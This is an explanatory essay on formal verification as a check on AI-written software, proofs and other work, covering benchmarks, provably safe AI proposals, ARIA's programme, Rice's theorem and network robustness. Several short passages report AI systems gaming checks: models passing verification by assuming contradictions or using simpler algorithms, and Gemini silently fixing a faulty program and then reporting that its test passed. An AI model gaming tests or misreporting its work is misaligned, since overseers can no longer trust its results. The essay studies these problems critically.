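Verified software has been rare because proofs took so much work. Thakur and colleagues cite more than 20 person-years for seL4, a verified microkernel (the small central part of an operating system). They name CompCert as the other big success of this kind of verification. For mathematics, Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated in 2005 that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a week.

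*The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* estimates what AI has saved, starting from a figure of 40 hours per textbook page. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper would have needed 166 × 20 × 40 = 132,800 hours of work. The Lean proof took 17 hours, about 8,000 times less, but that compares working hours with elapsed time on many computers. A reader's comment on the post puts the computing cost at one or two million dollars, roughly the price of 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time. On that basis, the saving is about thirteenfold. The factor of 20 and the dollar figure are both guesses, so we can conclude only that the cost has fallen a lot.

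De Moura argues that verification would save time if proofs were easy to produce. For example, he expects a company's months of testing software for new hardware to shrink to hours if an AI system can write the software and prove it correct in one go. He makes similar forecasts for aircraft and medical devices, where certification takes years. Some companies already use Lean for important components, such as Cedar, Amazon's system for deciding who may access what, and SymCrypt, Microsoft's encryption library. His larger claims are still predictions, and certification usually involves more than showing that the code meets a specification.

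Programs also change, and the proofs have to change with them. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) tests whether AI-written proofs still work when someone reorganises a program without changing what it does. According to the paper, 45 of VERINA's 46 human-written proofs begin by replacing the function's name with its code. A proof that depends on the code in this way may break even when the theorem is still true. This hardly matters if an agent can repair the proof in minutes, but each change that breaks the proof requires another repair.

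### When the specification is as hard as the program

A common objection is that a specification can be as long as the program and just as likely to be wrong. In VERINA, a typical specification has 4 lines and a typical program has 9, but the longest specification has 62 lines and the longest program has 38. For a few tasks, the specification and the program are almost the same. MD5, for example, is a procedure for turning a file into a short fingerprint. Thakur and colleagues left it out of CLEVER because they found that a specification would have to describe every step of the procedure.

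De Moura's solution is to use a simple program as the specification for a fast one. CLEVER deliberately avoids such specifications because a model could copy the simple program and then trivially prove that the copy meets the specification. That is a serious flaw in a benchmark, but a user would still get a correct program, though it might be slow.

AI-written specifications can fail by repeating the code in another form. In a forum discussion of *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, one programmer described specifications that AI tools had written in TLA+, a language for describing systems. Such a specification might define an order as valid if P or Q is true, then give as a "theorem" that an order is invalid if neither is true. The theorem follows directly from the definition, so proving it provides no evidence that P and Q are the right conditions.

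Another commenter disputed de Moura's claim that people can combine verified components with confidence. Suppose the web shop has one program that refunds cancelled orders and another that refunds lost parcels, each proven never to refund an order twice. A customer who cancels an order after the parcel is lost could still get a refund from each program. De Moura writes of proofs against a shared specification, which would prevent this if the specification limited the total refund for each order. Someone still has to think of that limit, and the theorems about the separate programs don't help them do so.

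The specification is still useful. A short list of conditions is usually easier to read than the code, and failed proofs expose many conditions that are too strong. Testing the conditions against wrong outputs like those in VERINA takes little effort and catches some that are too weak.

### Speed, timing and hardware

Specifications usually describe what a program returns, not how fast it runs. A slow sorting method can satisfy `Sorts` just as a fast one can. AlgoVeri requires particular algorithms, so Zhao and colleagues had a language model check whether each verified program used the right one. Gemini-3 Flash's score in Dafny fell from 56% to 40% after this check. Some of its programs had passed verification by assuming a contradiction, and others used a simpler algorithm than the task required.

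No theorem about an ordinary Lean function can establish that it is fast. Lean's axioms make two functions equal if they return the same output for every input, so the theorem would also hold for a slow function with the same outputs. To prove something about speed, people have to write a model of the program that counts its steps.

Programmers can still use proofs of equality to speed up a program safely. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), an agent looks for a replacement for a function together with a proof that the two are equal. It found verified improvements for 156 of VERINA's 189 programs. The proof guarantees that the output hasn't changed, but someone has to run the new version to find out how much time it saves.

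The same limit applies to timing leaks in encryption software. De Moura acknowledges that proofs about timing and memory layout need special languages built on top of Lean. Lean's logic also has no limit on memory, so a theorem that lean-zip's archive code extracts the right files wouldn't have ruled out the crash. To do that, the theorem would have had to include a limit on how much memory the code requests.

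Proofs about programs also assume that the hardware executes instructions correctly. If radiation flips a bit in a computer's memory, a verified sorting program can return a list in the wrong order. Engineers protect against this by using error-correcting memory or running the program on several machines and comparing the results.

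## How far formal verification can serve as a general check on AI work

Someone can write down what a correct result is for sorting a list or limiting a refund. This is harder when people ask an AI system to give medical advice, explain last month's sales, or run a laboratory robot without hurting anyone. Since 2023, several researchers have argued that proofs could cover even these cases, and that very capable AI systems will require them.

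### Provably safe and guaranteed safe AI

Lean is useful with untrusted authors because no system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement, and checking a proof takes little work. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) build on this in *Provably safe systems*. They would require AI systems to supply a proof of safety with whatever they propose, such as a program or a molecule, and have secure hardware refuse anything without one. In their example, terrorists use AI to design, make and spread a deadly virus. Under the proposal, the design software wouldn't release a molecule without a proof that it was safe for people, the DNA synthesis machine wouldn't make the virus, and the drones meant to spread it wouldn't take off.

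They expect that most programs in use would not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. A network would discover a method, and other tools would turn it into ordinary code with a proof. Tegmark describes a toy case in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. A network learned to add numbers, an automatic tool extracted its method as Python code, and the researchers used Dafny to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those the network had never seen.

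Addition is a favourable case because its specification is short and well known. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this kind of work as a priority but says it would cover only part of what an AI system can do. For example, a physicist could program a method for steering a rocket but not the image processing they use to recognise their mother.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of methods with three parts:

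- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces evidence, such as a proof, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The page-counting function's specification only relates inputs to outputs, so it doesn't need a world model. A specification that a car must never hit a pedestrian needs one, because it concerns what happens after the car's computer has sent its commands.

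The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm, which makes it possible to allow for errors in the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. If a proof covers n steps in the model, the system will meet the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is 0.1%, this is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. To guarantee 99% for 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about 0.001%. The proof adds no uncertainty, so the guarantee is only as accurate as the estimate of ε, which has to come from observing the world.

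### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The British research agency ARIA is funding tools for this approach. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has £59 million. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that AI systems could do valuable work in safety-critical fields with mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI systems should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks their outputs before they take effect.

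In late 2025 the programme dropped a plan to fund specialised AI models for writing proofs and moved the £18 million to its software tools. ARIA (2025) explains that it would probably have rejected every applicant, because general models were likely to acquire the necessary abilities. The decision looks right, given how well general models wrote Lean proofs in 2026. ARIA later cancelled a funding round for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity.

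In the new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives two reasons for the changes: AI had advanced faster than expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She chose cybersecurity partly because verification has already worked there. In an earlier American programme, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a helicopter that carries people.

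By December 2026, ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. The projects will test whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in everyday use, from programs that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

Ammann's two reasons for the change of course don't include a failure of world models, so the change doesn't refute the original idea. But ARIA will now test the hardest part of that idea, guarantees about physical systems, on a smaller scale than it first planned. The thesis also lowers the aim for scientific models, from checking that they are correct to checking that they are consistent. A consistent model of an epidemic never has more sick people than inhabitants, but it can still predict the wrong number.

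### Objections to proofs about the world

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) critiques both proposals in detail. He argues mainly that a proof covers a system of symbols, and the world may not behave like the symbols. NASA engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The guarantee didn't cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On these figures, perfect software would have cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

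Biology is harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would require simulating whole human bodies for years. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes of the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* says a proof about a virus's effects on people would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

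One reply is that the proposers also describe much narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesis machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. A proof could establish that the machine never makes a sequence on a given list. That would be useful, but the machine would still make a newly designed virus that wasn't on the list. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a system that limits the risk of harmful uses for any sequence, and Dickson's objection applies fully to that system.

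A world model often has to include people, whose behaviour nobody can predict precisely. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of things a person might do and proving that the system is safe for all of them. This can make the system very cautious. Suppose a pedestrian stands 2 metres from a car's path and might run at up to 4 metres per second. If the specification requires the car to be standing still before anyone could reach its path, the car has half a second to stop. If its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it can't drive faster than 4 metres per second, or about 14 km/h. To let it go faster, the specification has to include an assumption about what pedestrians normally do, and some pedestrian will eventually violate it.

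Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is also difficult to specify. Whether advice is harmful can depend on countless facts about the person who receives it. Requiring that a chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful would avoid this problem, but nobody has a reliable way to read a chatbot's beliefs. Developers could instead measure the number of complaints, for example. But a powerful system that optimises for few complaints may find ways to reduce them without reducing harm, much as coding agents game their tests.

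They reply that most other approaches to AI safety also have to define what the system should do, and that AI could help by finding cases in which two proposed specifications conflict. Specifying a whole system can also be easier than specifying its parts. For example, nobody can define exactly which camera images show a pedestrian, but it is much easier to specify that a self-driving car must not hit one.

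The proposers' most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage over a developer's assurance that the tests went well, because others can dispute the assumptions. But an explicit assumption can still be false. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* objects that if we are wrong about how the world works, a proof may not hold for what an AI system actually does. In a Rowhammer attack, for example, a program can change data in a memory chip by very rapidly accessing nearby parts of the chip. A proof that the program never writes to that data would be valid in the usual model of memory, but the data would still change.

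Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate models of the world must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs to predict only the consequences of one plan, while a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong. The attacker's model may also be encoded in a neural network that nobody can interpret.

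Even if a proof is correct and its model is accurate, the machine in use may not be the one the proof describes. Dickson asks how the owner of a DNA synthesis machine could know that the machine matches the one in the proof, down to its wiring. The user of an online chatbot can't inspect the computer running it at all. Tegmark and Omohundro want to solve this problem with secure hardware, and Ammann lists it among the programme's open problems.

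The same can happen with software. *Formal methods are not slopless* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that an AI system may replace a complicated program with a simpler one and prove the simpler one correct, even though the bugs were in the complicated parts. The post describes asking an early version of Gemini to write a test for a deliberately faulty sorting program. Gemini first corrected the program, then reported that the test had passed. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, calls this kind of substitution particularly insidious. The LessWrong post comes from people who still work on verified programs and who see the most promise in better ways of writing and checking specifications.

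The two sides disagree less about software than about the rest of the world. Dickson supports verifying the code of important systems, and Omohundro agrees that existing methods work better for software and chips than for AI systems and society. They disagree about how much AI will help. Dickson expects AI to make proofs easier to write, which it already has. But he doubts that expert-level AI would quickly produce accurate models of people and biology, because human experts have already spent millions of hours on the problem. So far, the big successes of machine-written proofs have been in mathematics and software, as he would predict.

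### Rice's theorem and proof-carrying code

Critics of formal verification sometimes cite a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties that depend only on how a program behaves, not on how its code is written. Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

To see why, suppose someone had such a procedure. Consider a program that never finishes, whatever its input, and assume that it lacks the property (if it has the property, the same argument works with "has" and "lacks" swapped). Let `good` be a function that has the property. For any program P and input x, we can write a new function:

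```python
def combined(y):
    run(P, x)
    return good(y)
```

If P finishes on x, `combined` behaves exactly like `good`, so it has the property. If P never finishes on x, neither does `combined`, so it lacks the property. The procedure could therefore determine whether any given program finishes on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

The theorem doesn't rule out proving something about a particular program, such as `pageCount`. It also doesn't apply to a checker that is allowed to reject harmless programs, such as one that rejects every program submitted without a proof.

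George Necula described such a system in 1997 and called it proof-carrying code. It works in four steps:

1. The user publishes safety rules, for example that a program may read only its own part of the memory.
2. The program's author sends the program together with a proof that it follows the rules.
3. The user's computer works out from the program itself what the proof has to establish, then checks it.
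4. The computer runs the program only if the proof is valid.

The user doesn't have to trust the author, because the third step uses the program that arrived. If someone tampered with it on the way, the proof will no longer fit unless the changed program also follows the rules. Comparator handles a Lean proof from a stranger in the same way, and Tegmark and Omohundro want to handle work by an AI system this way too.

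One drawback is that the computer rejects some safe programs. This is unavoidable for certain properties, such as never stopping with an error. If every program with this property had a proof, we could decide whether any given program has it by searching through all possible proofs while running the program on more and more inputs. We would eventually find either a proof or an error, but Rice's theorem rules out such a procedure. In practice, the author can usually rewrite a program to make it easier to prove safe.

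The other difficulty is writing the rules. Early uses of proof-carrying code checked simple rules, such as that a program must use every value according to its type. Tegmark and Omohundro would like rules such as "never invents bioweapons". The checker would work the same way, but somebody would first have to define a bioweapon in terms of what a program does.

### What people can prove about neural networks

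A neural network turns numbers into other numbers by a long but fixed calculation, so mathematicians can prove theorems about it. The usual theorem is about robustness near a given input. For an image a and a small number r, it guarantees that the network gives the same label to every image x whose pixel values all satisfy

|xᵢ − aᵢ| ≤ r

This rules out a known kind of attack, in which someone changes an image too slightly for people to notice, but the network labels it differently.

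Here is a tiny invented network with inputs a and b. It calculates h = max(0, a + b) and k = max(0, a − b), and it answers "cat" if the score h − k is positive. For a = 2 and b = 1, the score is 3 − 1 = 2. A simple way to prove robustness is to calculate a range for each quantity in turn:

| Quantity | Range if r = 0.1 | Range if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1.9 to 2.1 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| b | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
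| h | 2.8 to 3.2 | 1.8 to 4.2 |
| k | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 to 2.2 |
| h − k | 1.6 to 2.4 | −0.4 to 4.2 |

For r = 0.1, the score is always positive, so the network is provably robust. For r = 0.6, the range includes negative numbers, so the method fails to prove robustness, even though the network is robust there too. If a is at least b, the score is 2b, which is at least 0.8. If a is less than b, then k is 0 and the score is a + b, which is at least 1.8. The method fails because it treats h and k as if they could vary independently.

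Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact answer, but each `max` can double the number of cases. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 such units each, by ruling out most cases early. Faster methods that use ranges can handle bigger networks. *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, an overview with no date or named author, puts the limit at about a million neurons in specialised settings. That figure is rough, but large language models are far bigger.

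Robustness is also proved only for images that someone has chosen, and the network will be given others. The proof doesn't guarantee that the label is right either, so a network can be robust and still label a dog as a cat.

A certificate, which is a mathematical object that is hard to find but easier to check, can help verify networks that control machines. Suppose a network controls a heater, x is how far the room is above its target temperature, and the network changes the temperature by −u(x) each minute. If someone proves that u(x) lies between 0 and 2x whenever x is not 0, then x − u(x) is closer to 0 than x is. The room therefore gets closer to the target every minute, and nobody has to understand how the network chooses u. Ammann hopes that AI systems will find certificates for much larger systems, such as power grids. But the heater proof assumes that only the heater changes the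 temperature, so it no longer applies if someone opens a window.

Honesty is hard to verify formally, mainly because it is hard to state as a property of the network. Whether "the bridge is open" is true depends on the bridge, which isn't part of the network. Honesty also depends on what the network believes, and misleading someone with true statements can be dishonest too. Even robustness to small changes in wording would be the wrong goal, because adding "not" to a question can reverse the right answer. Rice's theorem isn't the main obstacle, because a network of fixed size that does a fixed amount of calculation has only finitely many possible inputs.

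### Which AI work a machine can check

How far a machine can check a piece of work depends mostly on whether someone can write its specification:

| Work | Is there a specification? | What a machine can check | What else needs checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | yes, often short | the whole proof | the statement and its definitions |
| Compiler | yes, if the language has exact rules | that the compiled program behaves like the original | the rules, and any unverified parts |
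| Protocol or access policy | yes, usually short | every order of messages, or every request | whether the rules are the right ones |
| Ordinary application | for parts of it | limits on money, access and lost data | whether it is useful and pleasant to use |
| Data analysis | for the calculations | that the code computes what it should | the data, the method and the conclusion |
| Experiment | for the procedure | safety limits and consistency | the measurements, by repeating them |
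| Advice | hardly ever | sums, quotations and fixed limits | nearly everything |

For the first three, formal verification is often the best check available. It is especially useful for protocols, because computers can exchange messages in far more orders than anyone could test. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura describes Veil, a tool based on Lean. Its developers used it to prove that a protocol called Rabia brings any number of computers to agreement. They also found an inconsistency in an earlier verification of Rabia, which two other tools had missed.

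A person still has to judge whether the rules are right. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, suggests that people choose the question and leave the answer to the verifier. For an access policy, the question might be whether nurses should be able to read every patient's file, and a hospital's staff and patients can discuss that without knowing Lean. De Moura makes a similar point about voting systems and medical devices, whose specifications involve choices about values. Making a specification public lets people see those choices, though it doesn't settle them.

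In an ordinary application, it often makes sense to prove something about a small part that everything else has to go through. Suppose the web shop lets a language model answer complaints and issue refunds. Nobody can prove that its decisions are fair, but the shop can send every refund through a short function, with all amounts in pence:

```lean
def step (paid refunded request : Nat) : Nat :=
  if refunded + request ≤ paid then refunded + request else refunded

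theorem never_over (paid refunded : Nat) (requests : List Nat)
    (h : refunded ≤ paid) :
    requests.foldl (step paid) refunded ≤ paid := by
  induction requests generalizing refunded with
  | nil => exact h
  | cons r rs ih =>
    rw [List.foldl_cons]
    apply ih
    unfold step
    split <;> assumption
```

The function `step` grants a refund only if the total refunded stays within what the customer paid, and `foldl` applies it to a list of requests one after another. The theorem guarantees that the total never exceeds the payment, whatever requests the language model generates. It would still hold if someone manipulated the model or replaced it with a worse one.

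But the theorem assumes that requests arrive one at a time. If the real program handles two at once, both might be checked before either refund is recorded, and the customer could get the money back twice. To find this fault, someone has to send many simultaneous requests to the real program and compare the totals with those from the Lean function. *Formal methods are not slopless* describes how one author used unit tests and property-based tests in this way, to compare a messaging program written in Go with its formal model. People have to check the rest, for instance by reading a sample of complaints to see whether the AI model refunded the right customers.

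In data analysis, the calculation is often the easiest part to get right. Suppose an agent reports that customers with free delivery spend £12 more per order. A proof can show that the code correctly computes the difference between the two averages for any data. Running the code on invented data with a known difference tests whether it reads the files properly. But if the shop offered free delivery only to its most loyal customers, they might have spent £12 more anyway, and only someone who knows how the shop chose them would notice.

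A proof can guarantee that a laboratory robot's program never heats a sample above a set temperature or mixes two chemicals on a list. A test run with water would show whether the robot follows the program. Whether a new drug works depends on how cells respond, so finding out requires doing the experiment and having another laboratory repeat it. Testing the thousand drugs an AI system can propose in an afternoon may take years.

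Advice is the kind of AI work that a machine can check least. If an AI system recommends a medicine, a program can confirm that the dose is below a fixed maximum and that a sentence quoted from the leaflet appears there. Both checks can pass even if the patient is allergic to the medicine. A doctor who knows the patient may catch the mistake, but some bad advice becomes apparent only when the patient doesn't get better.
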